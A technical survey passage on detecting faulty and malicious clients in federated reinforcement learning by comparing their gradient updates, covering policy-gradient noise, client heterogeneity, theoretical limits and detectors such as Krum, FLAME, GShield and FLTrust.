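# Detecting faulty and malicious clients in federated reinforcement learning by comparing their gradients

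## Federated reinforcement learning and how a participant can harm it

Federated reinforcement learning lets several machines or organisations train one decision-making policy together while each keeps its own experience private. The participants, called clients, might be robots, cars or hospitals. Each client tries out the shared policy in its own surroundings, works out how the policy should change, and sends only that proposed change, called an update, to a central server. The server combines the updates and sends back a new policy. Training together helps because experience is scarce. *Fault-Tolerant Federated Reinforcement Learning with Theoretical Guarantee* (Fan, Ma and colleagues, 2021) gives the example of hospitals that want a policy for clinical decisions. Each hospital has a limited number of admission records and cannot generate more, and the records are too sensitive to pool.

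The server never sees the experience a client used to compute its update, so it cannot check that the update follows from that experience. A robot with a failing sensor, or a client under an attacker's control, can send an update that degrades the shared policy for every client. One family of defences compares the updates, which are the only evidence the server has, and excludes or down-weights those that differ from the rest. How well this works depends on how much honest clients' updates already differ from one another and how closely a dishonest client can imitate them.

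### Policies, returns and the policy gradient

Reinforcement learning trains a system by trial and error. At each step the system observes a state *s*, takes an action *a* and receives a numerical reward. A policy, written $\pi_\theta(a \mid s)$, gives the probability of each action in each state. It is usually a neural network with parameters $\theta$. An episode is one run from start to finish, such as one attempt to land a spacecraft in a simulator. The return is the total reward of an episode, usually with later rewards counting for less.

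Training looks for the parameters with the highest expected return, $J(\theta)$. The policy gradient is the direction in parameter space in which $J(\theta)$ rises fastest. Nobody can compute it exactly, since that would mean averaging over every episode that could possibly happen, so a client estimates it from a sample. The classic estimate, REINFORCE, is

$$\hat g = \frac{1}{B}\sum_{i=1}^{B}\left[\sum_{h=0}^{H-1}\nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(a_h^i \mid s_h^i)\right]\left[\sum_{h=0}^{H-1}\gamma^h r_h^i - b\right]$$

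Here *B* is the number of sampled episodes, *H* is the number of steps in each, and $s_h^i$, $a_h^i$ and $r_h^i$ are the state, action and reward at step *h* of episode *i*. The discount factor $\gamma$, between 0 and 1, reduces the weight of later rewards, and *b* is a constant baseline, roughly the expected return. $\nabla_\theta$ is the vector of slopes with respect to each parameter. The first bracket is the direction that makes the episode's actions more likely, and the second is how much better the episode went than the baseline. The update therefore makes an episode's actions more likely if its return was above the baseline and less likely if it was below.

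For example, suppose a policy has one parameter and makes one decision, going left or right with equal probability. If the parameter is turned into a probability with the usual logistic function, the first bracket is +0.5 when the policy goes right and −0.5 when it goes left. One episode goes right and returns 10, another goes left and returns 2, and the baseline is 6. The contributions are 0.5 × 4 and −0.5 × −4, which both equal 2, so the estimate, their average, is also 2. The update therefore increases the parameter, and the policy will go right more often.

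### One round of training

Federated training repeats a cycle called a round:

1. The server sends the current policy parameters $\theta$ to all clients, or to a selection of them.
2. Each client runs the policy in its own environment and collects a batch of episodes.
3. Each client computes an update from those episodes and returns it. The episodes stay where they are.
4. The server combines the updates by some aggregation rule and moves the policy: $\theta \leftarrow \theta + \eta \cdot \text{AGR}(g_1, \dots, g_n)$, where $\eta$ is the step size.

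The standard aggregation rule is the plain average, which comes from supervised learning, where a model learns from fixed, labelled examples. *Communication-Efficient Learning of Deep Networks from Decentralized Data* (McMahan, Moore and colleagues, 2016) introduced it as Federated Averaging, or FedAvg, and weighted each client by the amount of data it held. To reduce communication, a client may take many gradient steps before it sends its parameters to the server, which averages them across clients. If each client takes only one step, this is equivalent to averaging the gradients. In federated reinforcement learning, the clients of Fan and colleagues send raw policy gradients, while clients in other systems send updated parameters. *Provably Robust Federated Reinforcement Learning* (Fang, Wang and Gong, 2025) writes FedAvg for this setting with equal weights, as does the arithmetic below.

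Suppose three clients train a policy with two parameters, and their honest updates are (1.0, 0.2), (0.8, 0.4) and (1.2, 0.3). The average is (1.0, 0.3). If the third client instead reverses its update and multiplies it by 2.5, it sends (−3.0, −0.75), and the average becomes (−0.4, −0.05). The policy then moves in nearly the opposite direction, even though the other two clients sent honest updates.

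The third client can do more harm if it knows what the others are sending. *Byzantine-Tolerant Machine Learning* (Blanchard, El Mhamdi and colleagues, 2017) proved that a single bad client can make any weighted average equal any vector it chooses. To make a plain average of *n* clients equal *U*, the bad client sends *nU* minus the sum of everyone else's updates. In our example, the third client can make the average (0, −1) by sending (−1.8, −3.6). Adding more honest clients doesn't prevent this, though the attacker then has to send a longer vector.

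Fan and colleagues measured the damage in HalfCheetah, a simulated running robot, with three bad clients out of ten. The bad clients either sent random vectors, ignored the policy and acted at random, or sent the true gradient multiplied by −2.5. Under plain averaging, two ordinary policy gradient methods did worse with all ten clients than with a single client alone. The factor of −2.5 looks well chosen. If all ten clients computed the same gradient, seven honest copies and three multiplied by −2.5 would sum to −0.5 times that gradient, so the average would just change sign. The clients that acted at random did the most harm, and neither method learned at all with them present. This is probably because REINFORCE-style estimates assume that the actions came from the policy, and an action to which the policy assigns very low probability can produce a very large gradient.

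Most federated learning software still averages the clients' updates. *Unveiling the Security Risks of Federated Learning in the Wild* (Chen, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) lists 14 platforms from industry and universities. All 14 offer FedAvg, and the survey found no built-in defence against bad updates in 11 of them.

### Faults, attackers and what they know

Many bad updates are accidental. In *FRL-FI*, Wan, Anwar and colleagues (2022) flipped random bits in the clients, the server and the messages between them while twelve clients learned to cross small grid mazes. Averaging diluted a fault in one client, but a fault in the server reached every client at once. The policy recovered after enough further training. This is broadly consistent with Blanchard's result, because a flipped bit is brief and random, while an attacker can push in the same direction every round.

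Theorists group all of these cases under one worst case, the Byzantine client, which may send anything, whether through a fault or malice. Jordan, Grötschla and colleagues (2024), in *Decentralized Federated Policy Gradient with Byzantine Fault-Tolerance and Provably Fast Convergence*, count even a missing or malformed message as Byzantine. Blanchard and colleagues include stalled processes and biases in how the data are distributed across clients. Their definition therefore puts an honest client with lopsided data in the same class as a saboteur, even though a detector would be wrong to exclude it. Jordan and colleagues, like Fan and colleagues, also let a client be Byzantine in one round and honest in the next, so a client that behaved honestly in earlier rounds may not be honest in the current one.

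A deliberate attacker can poison either the data or the model. In data poisoning, the attacker corrupts the client's experience and lets the client compute its update normally; the client that acts at random is a crude example. In model poisoning, the attacker writes the update directly, as with the reversed gradient. Model poisoning is stronger in principle, since the attacker can send any vector that corrupted data would have produced. Data poisoning may need less access, though, because someone who can tamper with a robot's surroundings need not control its software.

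Jordan and colleagues assume that fewer than half of the clients are bad where there is a trusted server, and fewer than a quarter where the clients have to agree among themselves without one. The limit of one half is hard to avoid for any method that only compares clients with each other, because once most clients are bad, the honest ones are the outliers. Experiments tend to use a proportion of bad clients fairly close to the limit. Fan and colleagues used 3 of 10, Fang and colleagues 9 of 30, and Zheng and Chen (2026), in *When to Intervene?*, 10 of 30.

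Chen and colleagues think such shares are unrealistic, at least in supervised federated learning across many consumer devices, where breaking into each device costs money and the server picks its participants at random. By their calculation, if a server draws 10 of 100 clients each round, an attacker must control 71 of the 100 to have a 99 per cent chance of controlling at least 4 of the 10. They suggest testing with 1 to 10 per cent of clients under the attacker's control. That advice applies only partly to federated reinforcement learning, because in a federation of ten robots or ten hospitals that all take part in every round, one bad client is 10 per cent of the total and two are 20 per cent, which is above the suggested range.

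An attacker's knowledge matters as much as the number of clients it controls. Jordan and colleagues assume an all-knowing attacker that reads every message, knows the algorithm and directs all the Byzantine clients together. Its main limit is that it cannot alter or delay messages between honest clients. In Fang and colleagues' work, the attacker always knows the aggregation rule, but it sees every client's update under full knowledge and only those of the clients it controls under partial knowledge. Zheng and Chen assume the least knowledge. Each compromised client sees the current policy, its own episodes and its own past updates, but knows nothing about the other clients or the server's aggregation rule.

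Chen and colleagues consider it impractical for an attacker to see honest clients' updates, partly because it would have to wait for the slowest client before computing its own and might then miss the deadline. This seems right for phones on bad connections. A defence that fails against an attacker with this access may still be worth having, but it can be relied on only as long as attackers don't gain that access.

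To compare clients, the server must be able to read each update separately and identify its sender. Plain averaging requires neither, which McMahan and colleagues listed as a privacy advantage. Secure aggregation, a cryptographic protocol used on some platforms, prevents the comparison because it reveals only the combined result to the server.

### Measuring disagreement between updates

Four quantities recur in nearly every detector. The Euclidean distance between two updates *u* and *v* is the straight-line distance, $\|u-v\| = \sqrt{\sum_k (u_k - v_k)^2}$. Cosine similarity, $u \cdot v / (\|u\|\,\|v\|)$, is the cosine of the angle between them. It is 1 for the same direction, 0 for a right angle and −1 for opposite directions, regardless of the updates' lengths. *Byzantine-Robust Distributed Learning* (Yin, Chen and colleagues, 2018) defines the coordinate-wise median by taking the median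 of each coordinate, so the result need not equal any update that a client sent. The median absolute deviation (MAD) measures the spread of a list of numbers. It is the median of the numbers' distances from the list's median.

Suppose seven clients send gradients to the server. Four are honest and send (3, 4), (3, 5), (2, 4) and (4, 4). Of the other three, one sends (3, 4) reversed, one sends it tripled, and one sends it rotated by about 16 degrees. The server compares each client's gradient with the coordinate-wise median of all seven, which is (3, 4).

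| Update | Vector | Distance from median | Cosine with median |
|---|---|---|---|
| Honest | (3, 4) | 0 | 1 |
| Reversed | (−3, −4) | 10 | −1 |
| Enlarged | (9, 12) | 10 | 1 |
| Rotated | (4, 3) | 1.4 | 0.96 |

The reversed and enlarged updates have the same distance score, although the enlarged one points in the right direction. Cosine similarity distinguishes them but gives the enlarged update a perfect score, even though it has three times an honest client's effect on the average. Many detectors therefore check both direction and length.

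The server needs a distance threshold to decide which clients to reject, and the MAD is useful for setting it. The seven distances are 0, 1, 1, 1, 1.4, 10 and 10. Their median is 1 and their MAD is about 0.4, so the two distances of 10 are some 22 MADs above the median. They are only about one and a half standard deviations above the mean, because they inflate both the mean and the standard deviation. The common rule of rejecting values more than three standard deviations from the mean would therefore miss them.

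The rotated update is the hardest to detect. It lies one MAD above the median distance, hardly further out than three of the honest clients, and a threshold tight enough to catch it would soon start to reject honest clients too. It does little harm in a single round, but a client that skews its updates in the same direction every round can do more. Yin and colleagues point out that a few bad updates can be hard to detect because they are moderate in size, yet still reduce performance considerably.

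Fan and colleagues give two reasons why all of this is harder in reinforcement learning than in supervised learning. The first is that the policy produces its own training data. One bad update changes which states the policy visits and which episodes it collects, so it changes what the honest clients learn from next, whereas a labelled photograph stays the same however badly the last round went. The second is that gradient estimates are noisy. In the earlier example of a policy that chooses between left and right, suppose that right is better on average, but that both sampled episodes go right and one of them, by bad luck, returns 0. The contributions are 2 and −3, so the estimate is −0.5, and an honest client has sent a reversed gradient. Larger batches make this rarer but require more episodes. Blanchard and colleagues could prove their own robust aggregation rule safe only where the noise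 is small compared with the length of the true gradient, which a server can't assume with policy gradients.

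## How much honest policy gradients differ

A detector that compares updates works only if honest updates resemble one another. As the left-or-right policy in the last section showed, an honest client can by chance send a gradient that points the wrong way. How often this happens depends on how large the noise is relative to the gradient, and a short calculation gives the similarity to expect between honest gradients.

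### The expected cosine between two honest clients

Suppose two honest clients run the same policy in identical environments, so that both have the same true gradient *m*. Each estimates it from *B* episodes, and they send

$$g_1 = m + e_1, \qquad g_2 = m + e_2,$$

where $e_1$ and $e_2$ are independent sampling errors that average to zero. Let *v* be the total variance of an estimate from a single episode, meaning the variances of all its coordinates added together. Averaging over *B* episodes divides this by *B*, so each error has an expected squared length of *v*/*B*.

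The inner product of the two updates is $\|m\|^2$ on average, because the errors are unrelated to *m* and to each other. The squared length of each update is larger, $\|m\|^2 + v/B$ on average, because noise adds length whichever way it points. Therefore

$$\cos(g_1, g_2) \approx \frac{\|m\|^2}{\|m\|^2 + v/B} = \frac{1}{1 + \dfrac{v}{B\|m\|^2}}.$$

The formula is approximate because it replaces random quantities with their averages. It works best when the noise is spread over many parameters.

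If the ratio $v/(B\|m\|^2)$ is 1, the noise is as long as the gradient, and the expected cosine is 0.5, an angle of 60 degrees. If the ratio is 9, the expected cosine is 0.1, and two honest clients with nothing wrong with them send updates that are almost at right angles. Collecting more episodes helps, but it soon becomes expensive:

| Episodes per client | Noise-to-signal ratio | Cosine between two clients | Cosine with the true gradient |
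|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 9 | 0.10 | 0.32 |
| 90 | 1 | 0.50 | 0.71 |
| 810 | 1/9 | 0.90 | 0.95 |

The last column is higher because only one of the two vectors is noisy. For the same reason, comparing each client with an average of the others works better than comparing it with one other client. With ten clients and a ratio of 9, the expected cosine between one client and the mean of the other nine is 0.22. No reference can raise it above 0.32 on average, because the client's own gradient is still noisy.

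Detection may still be possible when honest clients' gradients have a low cosine. At a ratio of 9, the expected cosine is 0.1 between two honest clients and −0.1 between an honest client and one that reverses its gradient. Detecting that difference depends on how much the cosine varies by chance. If the noise is spread evenly over 10,000 directions, the cosine varies by only about 0.01 and the two cases are easy to tell apart. If most of the noise lies in about 100 directions, the cosine varies by about 0.1 and the two cases overlap. A fixed threshold is a bad idea in either case, because a rule that rejects any cosine below 0.3, for example, would reject nearly every client.

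*An Empirical Model of Large-Batch Training* (McCandlish, Kaplan and Amodei, 2018) calls $v/\|m\|^2$ the gradient noise scale and uses it to predict how large a batch is worth collecting. In the simplest version of the theory, a step computed from *B* samples achieves a fraction 1/(1 + noise scale/*B*) of the progress that the exact gradient would give. This is the same expression as the cosine. A batch equal to the noise scale gives half the possible progress, and beyond that point extra samples help less and less.

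Honest clients' gradients therefore agree least in the federations that have the most to gain from pooling their experience. The server averages over all *n* clients, so the effective batch size is *nB*. If the operators choose it efficiently and set *nB* equal to the noise scale, each client's own noise-to-signal ratio is *n*, and the expected cosine between two clients' gradients is 1/(1 + *n*), or 0.09 for ten clients.

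McCandlish and colleagues expected reinforcement learning to have large noise scales, because environments are random and it is hard to tell which action earned a reward. They measured a noise scale of at least 10 million observations for an agent that played the five-a-side video game Dota 2, but far smaller ones for simpler games.

### Why agreement falls as training succeeds

Policy gradient training is meant to bring the policy to a stationary point, where the true gradient is zero. As the policy approaches one, $\|m\|$ shrinks, but the noise need not, because luck still affects how well each episode goes. If the noise doesn't shrink, the ratio grows without limit and the expected cosine falls towards zero. Across their tasks, McCandlish and colleagues found that the largest useful batch typically grew by a factor of ten or more during training. For a client with a fixed batch size and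 a starting ratio of 1, a tenfold increase in the ratio would lower its expected cosine with other honest clients from 0.5 to 0.09.

In some control problems the noise also grows. Han and Yang (2026), in *Non-Uniform Noise-to-Signal Ratio in the REINFORCE Policy-Gradient Estimator*, calculated the noise-to-signal ratio exactly for linear systems whose policy adds random Gaussian exploration to each action. When the size of the exploration, $\sigma$, is small compared with the spread of starting states, $\sigma_0$, the ratio in a one-step problem grows in proportion to $\sigma_0^2/\sigma^2$. Halving the exploration roughly quadruples the ratio, which would reduce a cosine of 0.5 to 0.2. The best policy in these problems doesn't explore at all, so the ratio goes to infinity as training approaches it. For neural network policies, Han and Yang proved only an upper bound on the variance, but the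 ratio also rose near the optimum in their experiments, including one with a simulated pendulum.

Han and Yang show that using an exact estimate of the expected return from each state as a baseline removes the blow-up in the linear case, but an estimate with a persistent error does not. Learned baselines do have such errors. Ilyas, Engstrom and colleagues (2018) found in *A Closer Look at Deep Policy Gradients* that the network meant to predict returns for a simulated walking robot was off by about 50 per cent, and that it reduced the variance of the gradient much less than the true values would have.

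Ilyas and colleagues also froze a policy for a simulated humanoid, computed its gradient ten times from separate experience, and measured the cosine between each pair. This in effect compares ten honest clients in identical environments. With the usual 2,000 steps of experience, the gradients agreed poorly, and agreement was worse later in training and on harder tasks. The cosine between an ordinary estimate and a near-exact gradient computed from ten million steps was sometimes zero or negative. The policies still kept improving, since many weak steps in roughly the right direction add up. The parameter changes that the algorithms made also agreed poorly, so sending these instead of raw gradients doesn't by itself solve the problem.

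They point out that the decline also happens because training code often fixes the number of steps in a batch rather than the number of episodes. If a robot learns to stay upright for 1,000 steps instead of 50, a batch of 2,000 steps contains 2 episodes instead of 40. *B* in the formula then falls by a factor of 20 while $\|m\|$ is also shrinking.

Poor agreement can even accompany good performance. In *Investigating the Impact of Action Representations in Policy Gradient Algorithms*, Schneider, Schumacher and colleagues (2023) compared several ways of controlling a simulated arm and found that the versions that learned best had the least accurate gradients. They suspect that those policies were closer to an optimum, where a small error can change the gradient's direction sharply. On a walking task, the same pattern held for the first 700,000 steps and then reversed.

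Even rough gradient estimates can be worth comparing. *GradAlign* (Yang, Du and colleagues, 2026) trains language models by reinforcement learning and scores each training problem by the cosine between its gradient and the gradient of a small trusted set of problems. In its standard setting, it estimates each problem's gradient from only 16 sampled answers and keeps the best-scoring quarter of 5,120 problems, which worked better than earlier selection methods. Detecting bad clients is harder, because wrongly excluding one of ten clients removes a tenth of the federation, while a few bad choices among a thousand problems hardly matter.

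In the extreme case, a client's gradient is zero. *SPEED-RL* (2025) notes that, for language models, the policy gradient for a problem is exactly zero when the model always solves it or never does. Cosine similarity with a zero vector is undefined, so a detector needs a separate rule for clients that have finished learning and for those that have never succeeded.

### Clients in different environments

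So far every client has had the same true gradient. In practice one robot works in an open hall and another in a crowded storeroom. Let $m_i$ be the true gradient of client *i*, let *m* now be the average over all honest clients, and let $\zeta^2$ be the average squared distance between $m_i$ and *m*. In a large federation, the expected cosine between two honest clients chosen at random becomes roughly

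$$\frac{1}{1 + \dfrac{\zeta^2 + v/B}{\|m\|^2}}.$$

More episodes shrink *v*/*B* but leave $\zeta^2$ alone. If $\zeta^2$ equals $\|m\|^2$, the cosine cannot rise above 0.5 however much experience the clients collect.

The average also hides which clients disagree. Suppose six honest clients have the true gradient (1, 0) and two have (0, 1). The cosine similarity is 1 within each group and 0 between them. With small batches, noise obscures this difference, and a detector might accept all eight. Larger batches reduce the noise, so the detector rejects the two unusual clients more reliably. More data therefore reduces false positives from noise but can increase those from heterogeneity.

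Disagreement between environments also tends to matter most at the end of training. At the best shared policy, the honest gradients sum to zero. Unless they are all zero, some pairs must have a negative cosine, so a rule that rejects negative cosines will reject honest clients even when their gradients are exact.

Theory gives a ceiling on these differences, but it is too loose to be useful. Beikmohammadi, Khirirat and Magnússon (2026) proved in *Personalized Federated Reinforcement Learning via Model-Agnostic Meta-Learning* that $\zeta$ is at most $G R_{\max}/(1-\gamma)^2$ if rewards are bounded and the policy responds smoothly to its parameters. Here $R_{\max}$ is the largest reward and $G$ limits how fast the log-probability of an action can change. For a simple table-based policy, $G$ is at most 2, so with rewards of at most 1 and a discount factor of 0.99, the ceiling is 20,000. Beikmohammadi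 and colleagues say that such constants describe the structure of the problem and are far from tight.

Jin and colleagues proved that averaging policies across different environments produces a worse solution as the environments diverge. Wang, Yang and Su (2026), in *Collaborative Yet Personalized Policy Training*, instead let clients share only part of what they learn. This did better than averaging everything in a test on a simulated hopping robot, where clients translated the policy's outputs into actions differently. There is little reason to expect similar gradients from clients when the same output leads to different actions.

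In *Beyond Easy Clients*, Tun, Thwal and colleagues (2026) trained eight simulated wheeled robots to reach a goal in five-metre arenas of varying difficulty. Four robots trained in an empty arena, two among 20 randomly placed pillars and two in a fixed grid of 25 pillars. Under plain averaging, a robot in the empty arena stopped improving at around round 30 of 60, while one among dense obstacles kept improving until the end. Half of the clients therefore had little left to contribute to the shared policy after around round 30.

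Tun and colleagues compared weighting clients equally, by the return they achieve, and by their own method, FedDIA, which favours clients whose local training improved the policy most, especially in hard environments. They repeated the test with one of the two grid robots broken, so it acted at random during training. The table shows percentage success rates in the grid and averaged over five environments.

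| Weighting | Grid, all working | Mean, all working | Grid, one broken | Mean, one broken |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Equal | 61.4 | 68.7 | 33.6 | 55.0 |
| By return | 35.9 | 57.9 | 56.6 | 67.0 |
| FedDIA | 75.1 | 75.5 | 75.9 | 75.6 |

Weighting by return shifts influence away from the grid robots, because returns are highest where the task is easiest. With all robots working, this cut success in the grid from 61.4 to 35.9 per cent, almost as low as when a broken robot was left in the average. A detector that mistook hard clients for bad ones might do roughly similar damage. The evidence is weak, because each figure is an average of three runs and weighting by return oddly did better with a broken robot than without one.

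The study measured success rates, not the angles between updates, but its set-up suggests how a detector would behave. Late in training, the four robots in the empty arena should send small updates that are mostly noise, while the two in the grid send larger ones in a consistent direction. A detector that measures distance from the median would therefore treat the two robots in the grid as outliers, although they have the most to contribute. FedDIA avoids this by using the returns that clients report before and after local training. A broken robot will report its returns accurately, but an attacker could report false ones.

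### An unusual minority or an attack

Suppose ten clients each send one number, and seven send 1 while three send 0. If the three are attackers, the right answer is the honest average, 1. If all ten are honest and three have unusual environments, the right answer is 0.7. The server receives the same ten numbers in both cases, so any rule must give the same answer in both. Choosing either 1 or 0.7 gives an error of 0.3 in the other case. The smallest worst-case error is 0.15, which comes from choosing 0.85.

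The same reasoning gives a general limit. Let a fraction $\delta$ of the clients send one vector and the rest send another at distance *D* from it. The two possible right answers are $\delta D$ apart, so every rule has an error of at least $\delta D/2$ in one of the two cases. When all the clients are honest, the spread of their gradients is $\zeta^2 = \delta(1-\delta)D^2$. Substituting this in gives

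$$\text{squared error} \;\geq\; \frac{\delta^2 D^2}{4} \;=\; \frac{\delta\,\zeta^2}{4(1-\delta)}.$$

The error therefore grows with the share of clients that might be bad and with how much honest clients differ. If honest clients don't differ at all, the limit is zero, because any client that disagrees with them must be bad.

*Byzantine-Robust Learning on Heterogeneous Datasets via Bucketing* (Karimireddy, He and Jaggi, 2020) proves a bound of this form for a whole training run. The proof assumes that at least a fraction $1-\delta$ of the clients are honest and that the spread of honest gradients never exceeds $\zeta^2$. Each honest client's loss must also be smooth, meaning that its gradient changes at a limited rate, and strongly convex, meaning that it curves upwards at least as much as some parabola. For any training algorithm, some set of clients meets these conditions but leaves the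 squared gradient at the final model at least a constant times $\delta\zeta^2$. More data or more rounds can't remove this error, because an attacker can behave in every round exactly as an honest client with different data would. The paper also gives a method whose error is of the same order, so the bound can't be improved by more than a constant factor.

Their experiments show that defences can reduce accuracy even when nobody attacks. Twenty honest clients trained a model to recognise handwritten digits, some much rarer than others. When every client had a similar mix of digits, all the rules they tried reached at least 97 per cent accuracy. When the digits were divided unevenly between clients, plain averaging still reached 98.8 per cent, but the coordinate-wise median fell to 80.4 per cent. Krum, the rule of Blanchard and colleagues, which keeps the one update closest to its neighbours,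 fell to 89.9 per cent. In effect, the models trained with these defences learned only the two or three most common digits, and larger batches didn't help.

Later work made the limit stricter. Allouah, Guerraoui and colleagues (2023), in *Robust Distributed Learning*, observed that a fixed cap on the spread fails even for simple regression, where honest gradients move further apart as the model moves away from its optimum. They allow the spread to be as large as $G^2 + \beta^2\|m\|^2$, where $G^2$ is a fixed part (unrelated to the *G* above) and $\beta^2$ sets how fast the rest grows with the average gradient. Again for smooth and strongly convex losses, they proved that with *f* bad clients out of *n* no algorithm can guarantee a bounded error unless

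$$\frac{f}{n} < \frac{1}{2+\beta^2},$$

and that even then the excess loss can be as high as $\dfrac{1}{8\mu}\cdot\dfrac{f}{n-(2+\beta^2)f}\,G^2$, where $\mu$ is the minimum curvature. With $\beta = 0$ the limit is the familiar one half. With $\beta^2 = 1$ it is one third. Three bad clients out of ten are then still below the limit, but the guaranteed error is four times as large as with $\beta = 0$.

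If $G^2$ is negligible and clients have unlimited data, the lowest expected cosine between honest clients' gradients during training is $c = 1/(1+\beta^2)$, and the limit on the fraction of bad clients becomes $c/(1+c)$. This limit is a third when $c$ is 0.5 and 9 per cent when $c$ is 0.1. It applies to the worst case among all problems with that much disagreement, so a particular federation may tolerate more bad clients.

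Linear regression is an easier case. Toso, Anderson and colleagues (2026), in *On the Gradient Heterogeneity Dynamics of Adversarially Robust Federated Regression*, showed that its $\beta^2$ comes only from sampling error and shrinks as clients collect more data. More data doesn't remove the gradient differences caused by real differences between clients. Their result assumes that all clients' inputs have the same covariance, which is unlikely to hold in reinforcement learning, where different environments lead the same policy into different states. Karimireddy and colleagues found another easier case. If one model can fit every client perfectly, all honest gradients vanish at the same point, and training can reach the exact optimum as long as the clients don't differ too much during training. A flexible policy might fit all eight navigating robots, since their sensors show what kind of arena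 they are in, but it can't if two environments look identical and require different actions.

### Does the limit apply to reinforcement learning?

Karimireddy, Allouah and their colleagues proved their theorems for supervised losses. Their lower bounds don't transfer directly to expected return, which is not usually a strongly convex or concave function of the policy's parameters. Some of the positive results transfer more easily. The guarantee for Karimireddy and colleagues' method holds without convexity if the objectives are smooth, the gradients are unbiased, and the noise and $\zeta^2$ are bounded. REINFORCE-style gradients meet these requirements under the conditions of Beikmohammadi and colleagues. Fan and colleagues' filter also requires bounded noise. But a guarantee in terms of $\delta\zeta^2$ is weak when the only proven upper bound on $\zeta$ is 20,000, and a small gradient doesn't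 ensure a high return.

The argument behind the lower bound does not depend on convexity, as the policy that chooses between left and right shows. Suppose that going right gives seven clients 1 more reward than going left, and that the other three send updates as if going left gave 4 more. When both choices are equally likely, the true gradients are 0.25 for each of the seven and −1 for each of the three. If the three are attackers, the policy should always go right. If they are honest, it should always go left, which is better by 0.5 on average over all ten clients.

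A policy that goes right with probability *p* loses 1 − *p* per episode in the first case and 0.5*p* in the second. The best compromise is *p* = 2/3, which loses a third of a point per episode in either case. No aggregation rule can guarantee a smaller loss, even with perfect gradients and unlimited rounds. A detector that rejects the three clients for their cosine of −1 is right if they are attackers, but if they are honest, the federation loses half a point per episode. Attackers would not need to forge a reversed gradient, because a client that trains normally on false rewards sends the same update as an honest client with those rewards.

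## Similarity tests developed for supervised federated learning

An attack and an honest minority can produce the same set of updates, so any detector that compares updates relies on an assumption about what honest ones look like. Researchers developed most existing detectors for supervised federated learning and tested them on image, text or network traffic classifiers. The detectors differ mainly in what they compare each update with.

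### Nearest neighbours

Blanchard and colleagues designed Krum on the assumption that honest updates lie close together. If the server expects at most *f* bad clients out of *n*, it gives each update the score

$$s_i = \sum_{j \in \mathcal{N}_i} \|g_i - g_j\|^2,$$

where $\mathcal{N}_i$ contains the *n* − *f* − 2 updates nearest to $g_i$. The update with the lowest score becomes the whole step. *Analyzing Federated Learning through an Adversarial Lens* (2018) gives the condition *n* ≥ 2*f* + 3. A bad update has at most *f* − 1 accomplices, so under this condition at least two of the neighbours in its score are honest.

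In the earlier example of seven clients, the condition allows for two bad ones, so each score covers three neighbours. The honest update (3, 4) has three neighbours at distance 1 and scores 3. The rotated update scores 8, and the reversed and enlarged ones score more than 270. Krum therefore uses (3, 4), even though three of the seven clients are bad. Krum is less reliable against subtler updates. In the same 2018 paper's test with ten clients, one attacker trained its update to serve both the ordinary task and its own, and Krum chose that update in 26 of 40 rounds.

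Using a single update also loses much of the benefit of federation. In the earlier example with ten episodes per client, averaging ten clients raises the expected cosine with the true gradient from 0.32 to 0.73. A variant, Multi-Krum, recovers some of that benefit by averaging several of the best-scoring updates.

Krum's guarantees are weak in such conditions too. *Fixing by Mixing* (2023) proved that a slightly altered Krum tolerates *f* bad clients out of *n* for any *f* below *n*/2, with a squared error of at most 6(1 + *f*/(*n* − 2*f*)) times the honest updates' average squared distance from their mean. For three bad clients out of ten, the factor is 10.5. At a noise-to-signal ratio of 9, the squared error can then reach about 94 times the squared length of the true gradient, so the bound allows a step in any direction.

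*FedStrategist* (Haque, Kamal and Hossain, 2025) compared Krum with other rules on CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs in ten classes. Five of the twenty clients were malicious and either multiplied their updates by a large factor or disguised them by matching the average length of honest updates. The table gives the final accuracy in per cent.

| Heterogeneity | Attack | Plain average | Median | Krum | FedStrategist |
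|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Strong | Enlarged | 20.2 | 27.4 | 10.0 | 28.7 |
| Moderate | Disguised | 39.4 | 33.3 | 21.4 | 38.8 |
| Weak | Enlarged | 43.3 | 44.4 | 40.0 | 44.3 |

Under strong heterogeneity, Krum did no better than guessing. Many clients then held photographs from only a few classes, so a single update from one of them taught the model only those classes. Haque and colleagues describe Krum as the best fixed rule under weak heterogeneity, but it ranks last there too in their own results. All the accuracies are low, and the study reports no spread across repeated runs, so the small differences mean little. Krum's failure under strong heterogeneity is better supported, because Karimireddy and colleagues found the same with unevenly divided digits.

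FedStrategist is a learning algorithm that chooses one of the other three rules in each round. It bases its choice on how much the updates vary in length, their average cosine similarity and the length of their mean, and it learns from changes in accuracy on images held by the server. Against the disguised attack, it chose plain averaging in 92 to 94 per cent of rounds, so we can learn little about detection from its score there.

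### The largest cluster

*FLAME* (2021) groups the updates with a clustering algorithm, HDBSCAN, and requires a cluster to contain more than half of the clients. HDBSCAN links the updates into a tree by their distances, keeps the branch with the most even density among those that are large enough, and labels everything outside it as noise. This method needs no estimate of the number of attackers, but it relies on most honest clients resembling one another. In the federation of eight robots that Tun and colleagues trained, a cluster would need at least five members, but no environment had more than four robots. Depending on how far apart their gradients were, the cluster would either span several environments or leave out some honest robots.

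*GShield* (Sameera, Nicolazzo et al., 2025) uses clustering only to estimate how similar clients' gradients normally are. Training starts with 5 to 15 "safe rounds", which the method assumes are free of attacks. In each safe round, the server computes cosine similarities between the clients' last-layer gradients, splits the clients into two clusters and keeps the larger. It records the mean $\mu$ and standard deviation $\sigma$ of the similarities in that cluster. After the safe rounds, it accepts a client with similarity $s$ only if $|s-\mu|/\sigma$ is below a threshold.

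The tests used 50 clients, up to a quarter of them malicious, and covered only label flipping, in which attackers relabel one class of examples as another. On one set of network traffic, with five safe rounds and a quarter of the clients malicious, the final model recognised 77 per cent of the attacked class with GShield and less than 1 per cent with FLAME, Krum, the median or a trimmed mean. The gap was much smaller on photographs of clothing, at 92 per cent against 81 to 89. These figures measure the final model's performance. Sameera and colleagues do not report how many malicious clients GShield caught or how many honest ones it rejected.

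### A trusted gradient

A server with some clean data of its own can compute a gradient $g_0$ and compare every client with that. *FLTrust* (2020) does this with about 100 examples, which people at the server's organisation can collect and label by hand. Each client receives a trust score, and the server then averages the updates after rescaling them all to the length of $g_0$:

$$TS_i = \max\{0, \cos(g_i, g_0)\}, \qquad g = \frac{1}{\sum_j TS_j}\sum_i TS_i\,\frac{\|g_0\|}{\|g_i\|}\,g_i.$$

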